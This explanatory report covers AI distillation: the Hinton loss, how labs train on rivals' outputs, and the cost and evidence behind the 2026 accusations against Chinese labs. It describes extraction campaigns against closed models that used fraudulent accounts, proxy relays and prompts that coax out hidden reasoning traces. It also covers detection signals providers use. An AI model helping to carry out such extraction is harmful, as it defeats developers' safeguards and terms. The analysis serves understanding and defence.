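# Distillation and alleged copying between AI developers: evidence, law, competition and policy

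## What distillation is and what is in dispute

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it costs less to run and answers faster, and a good student keeps most of the teacher's ability. Major AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Helen Toner (2026) noted in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

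A developer can also distil a model that belongs to someone else, by sending it questions and training its own model on the answers. Distillation is unauthorised when the original model's owner has forbidden it. Since early 2025 American developers have accused Chinese labs of unauthorised distillation, and in 2026 the US government made the same accusation. Most of the accused labs let anyone download their models, so the dispute is partly about free models competing with products that American companies sell.

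### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

How much a student model can learn from its teacher depends on access to the teacher. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek's R1. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 or Anthropic's Claude, stays on its owner's computers, and outsiders can use it only through a website, an app or an API, which lets programs send requests to the model and get answers. Companies measure the size of alleged copying campaigns in exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer.

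The difference in access matters because a language model computes much more than it outputs. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has 100,000 entries or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing each score by a number T, raising e to the power of the result, and dividing that by the sum of these values over all tokens. T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens get a larger share.

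An ordinary training example shows the student only which token was right. The teacher's probabilities hold more than that, and the classic method of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, uses the extra information. Their illustration comes from image recognition. A good model may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, yet that chance is many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. Ratios like this one show how the teacher generalises. The three Google researchers therefore trained the student to reduce a loss (a measure of error) with two parts:

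$$L = (1-\alpha)\,T^2\Big[-\sum_i p_i(T)\,\ln q_i(T)\Big] \;+\; \alpha\,\big[-\ln q_c(1)\big]$$

Here p_i(T) is the teacher's probability for token i at temperature T, q_i(T) is the student's, and c is the correct token. The left part shrinks as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The right part is the usual penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. The weight α sets the balance between the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results when the right part counted for much less than the left. Raising the temperature weakens the left part's influence on the student by a factor of about T², so the left part is multiplied by T² to compensate. Cho and Hariharan (2019) still used the same two-part form in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*.

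Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the vocabulary has only three words.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's score | Student, T = 1 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 2 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| sofa | 2 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.212 |
| moon | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.107 | 0.212 |

With T = 2, the left bracket is 0.886. Its minimum is 0.832, when the student matches the teacher exactly. If "mat" is the correct word, the right bracket is −ln 0.787, or 0.240. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 × 4 × 0.886 + 0.1 × 0.240, or about 3.21.

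The student in the table already prefers "mat", but it wrongly rates "sofa" and "moon" as equally likely. Training on "mat" alone cannot correct this, because it lowers the scores of both words by the same amount. Training on the teacher's probabilities raises the score of "sofa" and lowers that of "moon".

Hinton and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training set, so the student could learn about threes only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when classifying other digits. After they adjusted a single number in the student, it recognised 98.6 percent of the threes in the test. They chose that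 adjustment using the test images, which inflates the figure somewhat, but a student that had learned nothing about threes could not have come close.

With an open-weight teacher, a developer can run the model on its own machines and read out every probability. Matching these token by token takes extra work if the teacher and student divide text into different tokens. A closed API usually returns only the finished text, though some have also offered the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. In the example, the customer sees only the word "mat". The customer could ask the same question a thousand times, count about 867 mats, 117 sofas and 16 moons, and so recover the teacher's column at a thousand times the price. This is impractical for long answers because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every token.

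A developer who distils a closed model normally drops the left part of the loss, keeps the right part, and puts the teacher's written words where the correct answers used to be. This is supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Toner describes this approach as a way of making synthetic training data and distinguishes it from the 2015 method, which Google researchers designed for image and speech recognition. Each token of text holds less information than a full set of probabilities, and the distiller makes up for that by using more text. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that leading AI developers founded to work on safety. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists the number of answers a distiller can collect and the computing power it can train with among the factors that determine how capable the student becomes.

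Long answers are more useful for distillation than short ones because they can show a student how to reach a solution. Current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies that run closed models usually hide the trace or show only a summary, and the Forum puts attempts to extract it among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A teacher can write the tasks or score the attempts. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that Chinese labs wanted to use its model Claude for all these purposes.

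### Five acts that people call copying

Politicians and journalists use "copying", "theft" and "distillation" for at least five different acts. Each requires different evidence, and some are ordinary.

Distillation, in the strict sense, is training a model on another model's answers. Nobody objects when a company does this with its own models, which is routine, or when an open-weight model's licence permits it. Academics also distil closed models, and Toner says most people consider this legitimate as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. Disputes arise when competitors do it. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. Anthropic also does not sell Claude in China.

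The accusers' own definitions of illicit distillation are narrower than these contract terms. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), "illicit distillation" means a campaign that is unauthorised, covert and industrial in scale. A small team that openly trained a rival model on a few thousand of Claude's answers would break the terms but fall outside that definition. Much of the Chinese work on record is of this open kind, since teams that hide behind false accounts do not normally publish their methods. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents for a story that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Among them is a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI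 model and built 10,750 training examples in two languages.

The same researchers then used those examples to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a model whose weights are published. Open-weight models are meant to be used this way, and doing so is acceptable wherever the licence allows it. Many American companies build on Chinese models, whereas the accusations are that Chinese companies copy American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months studying American companies' use of Chinese models, and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Their chairmen treat it as a security problem, chiefly because buyers may not know what they are running.

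A developer can also download another developer's weights in the same way and falsely claim to have built the model. The chairmen observe that a model can pass through several products under new names without any sign of where it came from. Whether a renamed derivative breaches the original licence depends on the licence, but the claim to have built the model is deceptive either way. Evidence of this is easier to find than evidence of distillation, because the copy still contains the original weights or a lightly altered version of them, while a student model trained only on the original's answers has its own weights.

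Relaying users' requests to another model involves no training. Many services do it openly, telling customers which model they are paying for. Proxy services, which Chinese users call "transfer stations", pass requests to American models through their own accounts, so the model's owner cannot tell who is asking. A developer that relays requests in secret also deceives its customers. Anthropic alleges that the Beijing company Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. Relaying becomes distillation only if the company doing it keeps the exchanges and trains a model on them, which Anthropic says Moonshot also did.

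Stealing unpublished weights is the most serious of the five, and no one defends it. The thief has to take the file itself, which Toner puts at several terabytes for a leading model, but then has the whole model without the staff, months of work or money that went into it. The developer of a distilled model still has to design and train it, though the teacher's answers let the developer speed up or skip some stages. The thefts Toner lists are of other things. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google engineer took files about the company's AI chips, and hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American labs.

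The House chairmen's claim that Beijing "is using stolen intelligence to close the gap" refers to harvesting models' answers through proxies and false accounts. That may be wrongful, but it is a different act from taking a file of weights.

### The parties and their positions

The accusers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the White House, three US security agencies and two House chairmen. The labs they accuse include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Xiaomi and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

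The American side says these labs used false accounts and resellers to collect answers on an industrial scale, against the owners' terms. It also says this explains much of why Chinese labs have progressed so quickly, and that it produces capable models without matching safeguards.

Chinese officials say that distillation is a standard technique, and they told American counterparts in July 2026 that they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. People familiar with the Chinese labs say that distillation is only one cause of the labs' progress, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

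The Chinese defence, as far as it is on record, disputes what the practice amounts to and how much of the labs' progress it explains, but does not deny that it happens. The record is thin. AsiaOne attributes its account of the July meeting to an American official and its account of the labs' progress to two unnamed people. Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions. Writers at a centre of Fudan University in Shanghai see in the American campaign a deeper unease about China's advances, especially its open-source models.

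The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses, and it has combined the accusation with a request for tighter export controls, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

Americans also disagree about how much the copying helped. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Five months earlier, Toner told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation. But she thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese labs follow so closely, and she said that public information did not settle how large its role was. The agencies had intelligence that she did not, but they published their conclusion without a measurement that outsiders could check.

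### Outline of events, January 2025 to November 2026

- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation from its own models.
- February 2026: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each complained of distillation by Chinese firms, as Desmarais reported in *The AI Cold War* for Euronews, and Anthropic put its own count at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
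- 22 April 2026: the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to authorise sanctions against foreign distillers, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.
- 23 April 2026: Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memorandum to federal agencies, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.
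- June 2026: the largest campaign that Anthropic has alleged was under way, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July that the company attributes to Alibaba.
- 8 September 2026: the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in their joint advisory.
- 10 September 2026: Anthropic said that it had disrupted further campaigns by seven labs based in China.
- 15 November 2026: the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule against the remote use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.
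- 19 November 2026: the rule took effect, and data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China now need a licence for such chips, as lawyers explain in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- 20 November 2026: the two House chairmen published their report on Chinese models in American business, with recommendations that include penalties for unauthorised distillation.
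- 26 November 2026: Reuters reported, in a story that The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's next flagship model, on the word of one unnamed person.

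## How a lab trains a model on a rival's answers

To train on a rival model's answers, a lab chooses what to ask the model, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and turns the rest into training examples. It then has to fit those examples into a training process with several stages.

In pre-training, the new model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the public internet. Many labs add mid-training, which works the same way on a smaller, better collection of text. Post-training follows, and it consists of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which labs often alternate between.

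American labs also use rivals' answers. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk said that AI companies generally do this. When pressed, he answered "Partly". Nathan Lambert quotes the testimony in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, 2026). Lambert worked on Olmo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and says that Olmo too learned from a mix of open and closed models.

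### From prompts to training examples

Getting the prompts is often the hardest part of distillation today, according to Nathan Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Good prompts are ones the student model cannot yet answer well, because easy questions only produce answers it could already have written. For mathematics and code, it also helps if a program can check the result.

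A lab can get prompts from its own customers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi submitted their users' conversations with their own models to Claude. Real conversations reflect what people want from a model, which is hard to invent. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, which gave it both prompts and answers. A lab can also ask the teacher to make up the prompts. Anthropic says Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of conversations between a developer and a model.

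To collect the answers, a lab sends the prompts and saves the responses. A single task can take many exchanges. A coding agent, which is a model that does a job by running commands and reading the results, sends a new request after each step. If an average task takes 50 requests, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba amount to about 3 million tasks.

Next the lab filters the answers. It can ask for several answers to each prompt and keep only those that pass a check, a procedure called rejection sampling. The check may compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known result, or run code against a set of tests. A legal memo has no such check, so a person or a model has to judge it.

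Correct answers can still make poor training material. Lambert reports that Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open project that publishes fine-tuning data, have struggled greatly to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. He had already noted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that some teachers' answers unexpectedly make the student worse. A lab therefore has to train on samples and measure the results, which takes its own staff and computing power.

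Each answer that survives becomes a training example, consisting of the prompt, the reasoning trace if the lab has one, and the final answer. Training reduces the usual penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, averaged over every token that the teacher wrote:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where x is the prompt, y_1 to y_n are the teacher's tokens, and q is the probability that the student gives to each token after reading everything before it. Suppose the teacher's answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The three terms are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223, and the loss is their average, 0.340. Most of it comes from the second token, where the student was least inclined to write what the teacher wrote, and training changes the student most at that point. Text that the student would have written anyway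 teaches it almost nothing.

### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24. The final answer, 408, doesn't show the student how to calculate it. A trace might split the problem into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, add the two and check the sum. The student can nearly do each of these steps already, so learning to predict them gives it a method that also works on other multiplications. On a hard problem, the trace may run to thousands of tokens, including false starts and the points where the teacher identifies them, while the answer may be a single line.

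Lambert thinks that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. OpenAI has tested a narrower version of this claim. It trained some student models on exact traces of coding and defensive security work and others on high-level summaries of the same kind of work, then gave the students supervised fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning. The students with exact traces did better, according to O'Shei's account of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). O'Shei doesn't give the size of the difference, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to publish a result that justifies hiding traces. Still, one would expect this result from the loss above, since a summary leaves out most of the steps.

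OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) justifies hiding reasoning traces on the grounds that they can reveal information withheld from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. Google's Gemini used to show its traces, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation probably led Google to stop. When traces are hidden, customers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot read, and O'Shei objects that they also lose an early sign that an agent is going wrong. Anthropic says Chinese labs have sometimes obtained hidden traces anyway.

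### Teacher, task writer, judge and cleaner

A rival's model can do more than supply answers for a student to imitate. The roles differ greatly in how many exchanges they require.

| Role of the rival's model | What the lab gets | Where the lab uses it | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Worked answers, with traces if possible | Mid-training and supervised fine-tuning | Thousands for one narrow skill, about a million or more for a general set |
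| Task writer | Problems, test environments and checks | Reinforcement learning | Tens of thousands |
| Judge of stored data | Scores for examples | Filtering before training | At least one per example |
| Judge during training | A score for each attempt by the student | Reinforcement learning | Possibly millions |
| Cleaner | Corrected and reformatted text | Any stage | At least one per item |

Lambert says a supervised fine-tuning set typically contains around a million prompts with high-quality answers. A narrow experiment needs far fewer. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from o1.

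A lab needs fewer exchanges with a rival's model if it asks for tasks rather than answers, because the student can attempt each task many times. A task for reinforcement learning needs a way to score the result, and often a test environment, such as a working copy of a software project in which the student can edit files and run the tests. If a lab has 20,000 tasks, the student makes 16 attempts at each, and the lab goes through the whole set ten times, the student writes 3.2 million attempts of its own. The rival's model may have written the tasks in a few tens of thousands of exchanges. According to Anthropic, getting "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for reinforcement learning was one of the two main aims of the campaigns it described in February 2026. It later alleged that Zhipu (Z.AI) had used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Xiaomi had used it to rebuild developers'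 working environments from records of their sessions.

Some tasks cannot be checked mechanically. The Center for a New American Security (2026), in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities*, gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language while preserving every feature. Only a very capable judge can tell whether the conversion succeeded. A lab may give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each.

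If the rival's model grades every attempt while the student trains, the example above requires 3.2 million gradings. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude for rubric-based grading, but DeepSeek's whole campaign came to little more than 150,000 exchanges, and some of those had other purposes. That would not cover half of one pass through 20,000 tasks. Lambert infers that DeepSeek was running a small experiment or getting an internal model started. Getting an internal model started would take far fewer exchanges than live grading, because a lab can collect some graded examples once, train its own judge on them and then use that judge as often as it likes.

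The Frontier Model Forum notes that a distiller can also ask a judge model to explain how it grades, including its criteria and how it finds errors, and use the explanation to teach reasoning. The Forum also describes a method in which the lab trains a separate model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's answers to the same prompts. The student earns a reward when this model classifies its answers as the teacher's. This method requires the teacher's answers but no scores from the teacher.

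Cleaning data can take more exchanges with a rival's model than collecting answers to train on. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu and says most of them were used to clean distilled output. Cleaning removes errors and puts text into a uniform format, so the number of exchanges grows with the amount of data.

Some data cleaning is hard to classify. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to produce a first batch of data and trains a small model on it to convert PDF files into plain text, as the Allen Institute did to build its olmOCR tool. The small model then converts a huge number of documents, and the developer trains a new model on them. The new model's training data may contain no text written by GPT, but GPT made that data cheaper to produce.

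Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of using Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba of using it to help build infrastructure for developing models. These alleged uses are not distillation, because Claude acted as a programming assistant and no student model was trained on its output.

### Why reinforcement learning comes afterwards

According to Lambert, distilled data matters most in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, which he sees little point in separating for this purpose. In these stages, the data begins to teach the model to reason through a problem before answering. A long process follows, in which the lab produces and filters more fine-tuning data and trains the model with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

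Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because a task it always fails leaves no successful behavior to strengthen. If the student solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is only 1.6 percent. If a few good examples raise its success rate to one in twenty, that chance rises to 56 percent. Such examples therefore help a lot when the student starts near zero. Lambert expects them to help most when a lab moves into a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead.

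Starting with a rival's answers is helpful but not essential. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples. A lab can also have its own model try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successful attempts, and repeat. This takes more computing power than using a rival's answers.

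A rival's answers cannot replace the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning. Scoring those attempts lets training discourage mistakes that the student tends to make, whereas another model's solution may follow a path that the student would never have taken. The lab has to generate the student's attempts on its own chips, and Lambert says that this takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning.

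Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a range of open-weight models on the same mathematics questions, some by distillation and some by reinforcement learning, and tested them on three standard sets of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone.

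The researchers also measured how often a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning did better than distillation when k was one, but worse when k was large. They attribute this to the loss used in distillation, which is very high when the student gives a low probability to anything the teacher writes. The student therefore spreads its probability over more kinds of answer, including some wrong ones, and can sometimes solve a wider set of problems. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on answers that have already worked, which makes the student reliable on problems it could previously solve only some of the time.

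This experiment is good evidence for the order of the stages but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a leading lab. The researchers lacked the computing power to run the combined method on models with more than three billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Leading labs build models hundreds of times larger and train them on much more than mathematics.

The Center for a New American Security goes further, arguing that the benefit of the rival's answers compounds across these stages. A better starting model solves more tasks during reinforcement learning and so learns better strategies, and its improved answers can then be used in the next round of pre-training. Lambert agrees that the stages build on each other but thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because labs have greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He also says that post-training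 increasingly relies on multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and several teachers guide it. The teachers usually supply the probabilities they would have given to each token, which a closed rival's API does not provide in full.

### What the answers cost

If each exchange returns 2,000 tokens and the model's owner charges 25 dollars per million output tokens, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation would contain 32 billion output tokens and cost about 0.8 million dollars. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would contain 302 billion output tokens and cost about 7.6 million dollars.

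Pre-training uses far more text. DeepSeek pre-trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, and the two totals above are about 0.2 percent and 2 percent of that. The Center for a New American Security says a large training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars today and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of more than 1 billion by 2027. The answers would cost 0.3 percent or 2.5 percent as much as a 300-million-dollar run. But some runs cost far less. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at under 6 million dollars, which is less than the larger of the two bills for answers.

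Fine-tuning sets are a closer comparison, since most of the answers go into them. Olmo 3's set had about 20 billion tokens, according to Lambert, and Epoch AI estimates that R1's had 6.4 billion. Thirty-two billion tokens would exceed either one, and 302 billion would be about 15 times as large as Olmo 3's.

Lambert assumes much longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for the February campaigns. The Center for a New American Security relies on his estimate when it says that each accused lab's share would be "orders of magnitude" larger than R1's fine-tuning set. If the labs had equal shares, each would be about 8 to 21 times larger, which is one order of magnitude. The shares were far from equal, though, with MiniMax accounting for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total at most 4 billion tokens, fewer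 than R1's fine-tuning set.

The cost in millions of dollars changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumed tokens per exchange | 16 million exchanges | 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 500 output | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 2,000 output | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| 2,000 output and 20,000 input | 2.4 | 22.7 |
| 10,000 output | 4.0 | 37.8 |
| 25,000 output | 10.0 | 94.4 |

The third row assumes that input costs 5 dollars per million tokens. Coding agents use a lot of input because each new request usually includes the whole record of the work so far. The first row suits judging better, since a judging model may return only a score and a short comment. The real bills may have been lower than any of these estimates, because Anthropic says that proxy services used stolen credit cards and API keys, in which case somebody else would have paid.

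Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as teachers or graders during reinforcement learning, partly because it would cost too much and partly because such graders are unreliable. If each grading took 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the 3.2 million gradings in the earlier example would cost about 200,000 dollars at the assumed prices. Longer attempts, more tasks or a more expensive model could make this many times higher, but for a run of this size, the graders' unreliability seems a better reason for doubt than the cost.

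The usual alternative to a rival's answers is human work. American labs buy much of their training material from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay software engineers and other professionals to produce and evaluate it. At an assumed $50 per worked solution, a million solutions would cost $50 million. A million answers from a rival's model would cost $50,000 if each were 2,000 tokens long, or $625,000 if each were 25,000 tokens long. The rival's computers also generate the answers, which helps a lab that cannot buy enough chips.

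After visiting Chinese labs, Kevin Xu argued in the newsletter Interconnected (2026) that China has no comparable data industry, and that one team had found local vendors' work too poor to use. He expected independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to depend on distillation much more than labs inside large technology companies, which have data from their other businesses. Anthropic has since attributed its largest campaign to Alibaba, a large technology company, which suggests that a shortage of data is not the only motive. The low cost of distillation would appeal to both kinds of lab.

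## Judging the evidence from traffic records and documents

Nearly every figure given so far for Chinese labs' use of Claude comes from Anthropic, which can read its own logs but cannot see what happens within the labs. An accusation of unauthorised distillation consists of four claims: that someone sent the requests, that a particular lab was behind them, that the lab kept the answers, and that it trained a released model on them. A provider's logs are very good evidence that requests arrived and weaker evidence of who sent them. They show what happened to the answers only in special cases.

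### The published counts

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It gave no start or end dates, so outsiders cannot calculate rates from these totals. The roughly 24,000 accounts involved averaged about 700 exchanges each.

In a threat report from the same month, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini models write out their reasoning. Google did not name a company. The campaign was less than one percent the size of Anthropic's February total, but still large enough to teach a student model a narrow skill.

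Anthropic's September report covers seven labs and gives counts for five of them. The table adds daily averages, calculated by treating "May to July" as the full 92 days.

| Lab | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Observation window | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.64 million | nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool of unstated size |
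| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 5,380 in the network that relayed customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 864,000 | none given |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 273 in a ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | over 1,500 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. Anthropic may have reported DeepSeek's 14 days because they were busy, so they don't support an estimate of 79 million exchanges over three months. Zhipu's traffic was very uneven. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to it in ten days of June, and if those days fall within the 17 days, the other seven account for only about 0.4 million. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, almost twice its average.

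DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 in February to 12.1 million in two weeks of July. DeepSeek may have collected far more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. The July figure may also include requests from DeepSeek's own customers, which Anthropic says DeepSeek secretly relayed to Claude.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter that Reuters reported on 25 June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. A June count would normally be lower than the September count without contradicting it, because the campaign was still running. At the average rate, about 61 million of the 151 million exchanges would have come after 25 June. Alibaba also moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first, and investigators who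 find a new pool can add its earlier traffic to the total.

Anthropic's counts cover only Claude. In one campaign, which Anthropic says was meant to make Zhipu's model better at hacking, Zhipu took its answers mainly from another American lab's top model and used Claude mostly to grade them, so Anthropic's count would miss most of that campaign. The counts are also too high as a measure of training material, since not every exchange was used for training. Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the customer requests it relayed.

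### The joint advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. Its number, AA26-251A, appears in WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to American water utilities. The agencies and Anthropic both accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.AI. StepFun appears only in the advisory, and Xiaomi and SenseTime only in Anthropic's report.

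The NSA, CISA and FBI give no count for any company. They write that the six companies together extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which is too vague to test. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, Anthropic's five September counts alone would total about 380 billion tokens.

The agencies do list the American models that they say each company distilled, but the lists contain mistakes or at least oddities. They write that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had also published the original V3 and R1 by January 2025. It updated both later, so the agencies may mean the later versions, but then the period they give is wrong.

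Moonshot's list has 18 entries, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. One is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that allows almost any use, including distillation. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, are the same Google model under its official name and its nickname. The accusation may still be true, but these entries suggest that someone compiled the lists from names in raw records without much checking, so a model's presence on a list may not reflect a careful finding about that model.

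How far the advisory confirms Anthropic's account depends on where the agencies got their information. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it could know things about the labs that no provider knows. For instance, the agencies say the labs built systems to detect when a provider was tampering with its answers. That would be hard to learn from request logs unless a lab had asked the American model to write the software.

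Other passages closely follow what Anthropic had already published. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The agencies describe the same method, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026), a summary of the advisory, attributes this to Moonshot instead. Both companies may have done it, or someone may have confused them.

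The accusers' statements had overlapped before. A State Department cable in the spring accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*. Anthropic had named the same three labs in February. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to work together against distillation. Sharing records should make their attributions more accurate, since each company sees only its own part of a proxy service's traffic, but three matching accusations may then rest on one set of records.

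### From an account to a company

A provider that suspects distillation looks for accounts that behave as a group. Each request comes with an account name, network address, time and some details of the software that sent it, and the account has a payment method. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. According to Paganini, the agencies recommend looking for signs such as one account logging in from many addresses, use around the clock with no human pauses, and new accounts that immediately hit their maximum usage.

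The volume of requests from a single account is a poor guide to whether it is being used for distillation. At Alibaba's peak, each account averaged around 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, and a developer running several coding agents could produce as many. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through its network of 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is too few for anyone to notice a single account.

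Grouping the accounts does not identify their owner. In February Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on request details, the computers and networks involved, and timing that fitted the company's published product plans. It added that other companies in the industry had in some cases seen the same actors.

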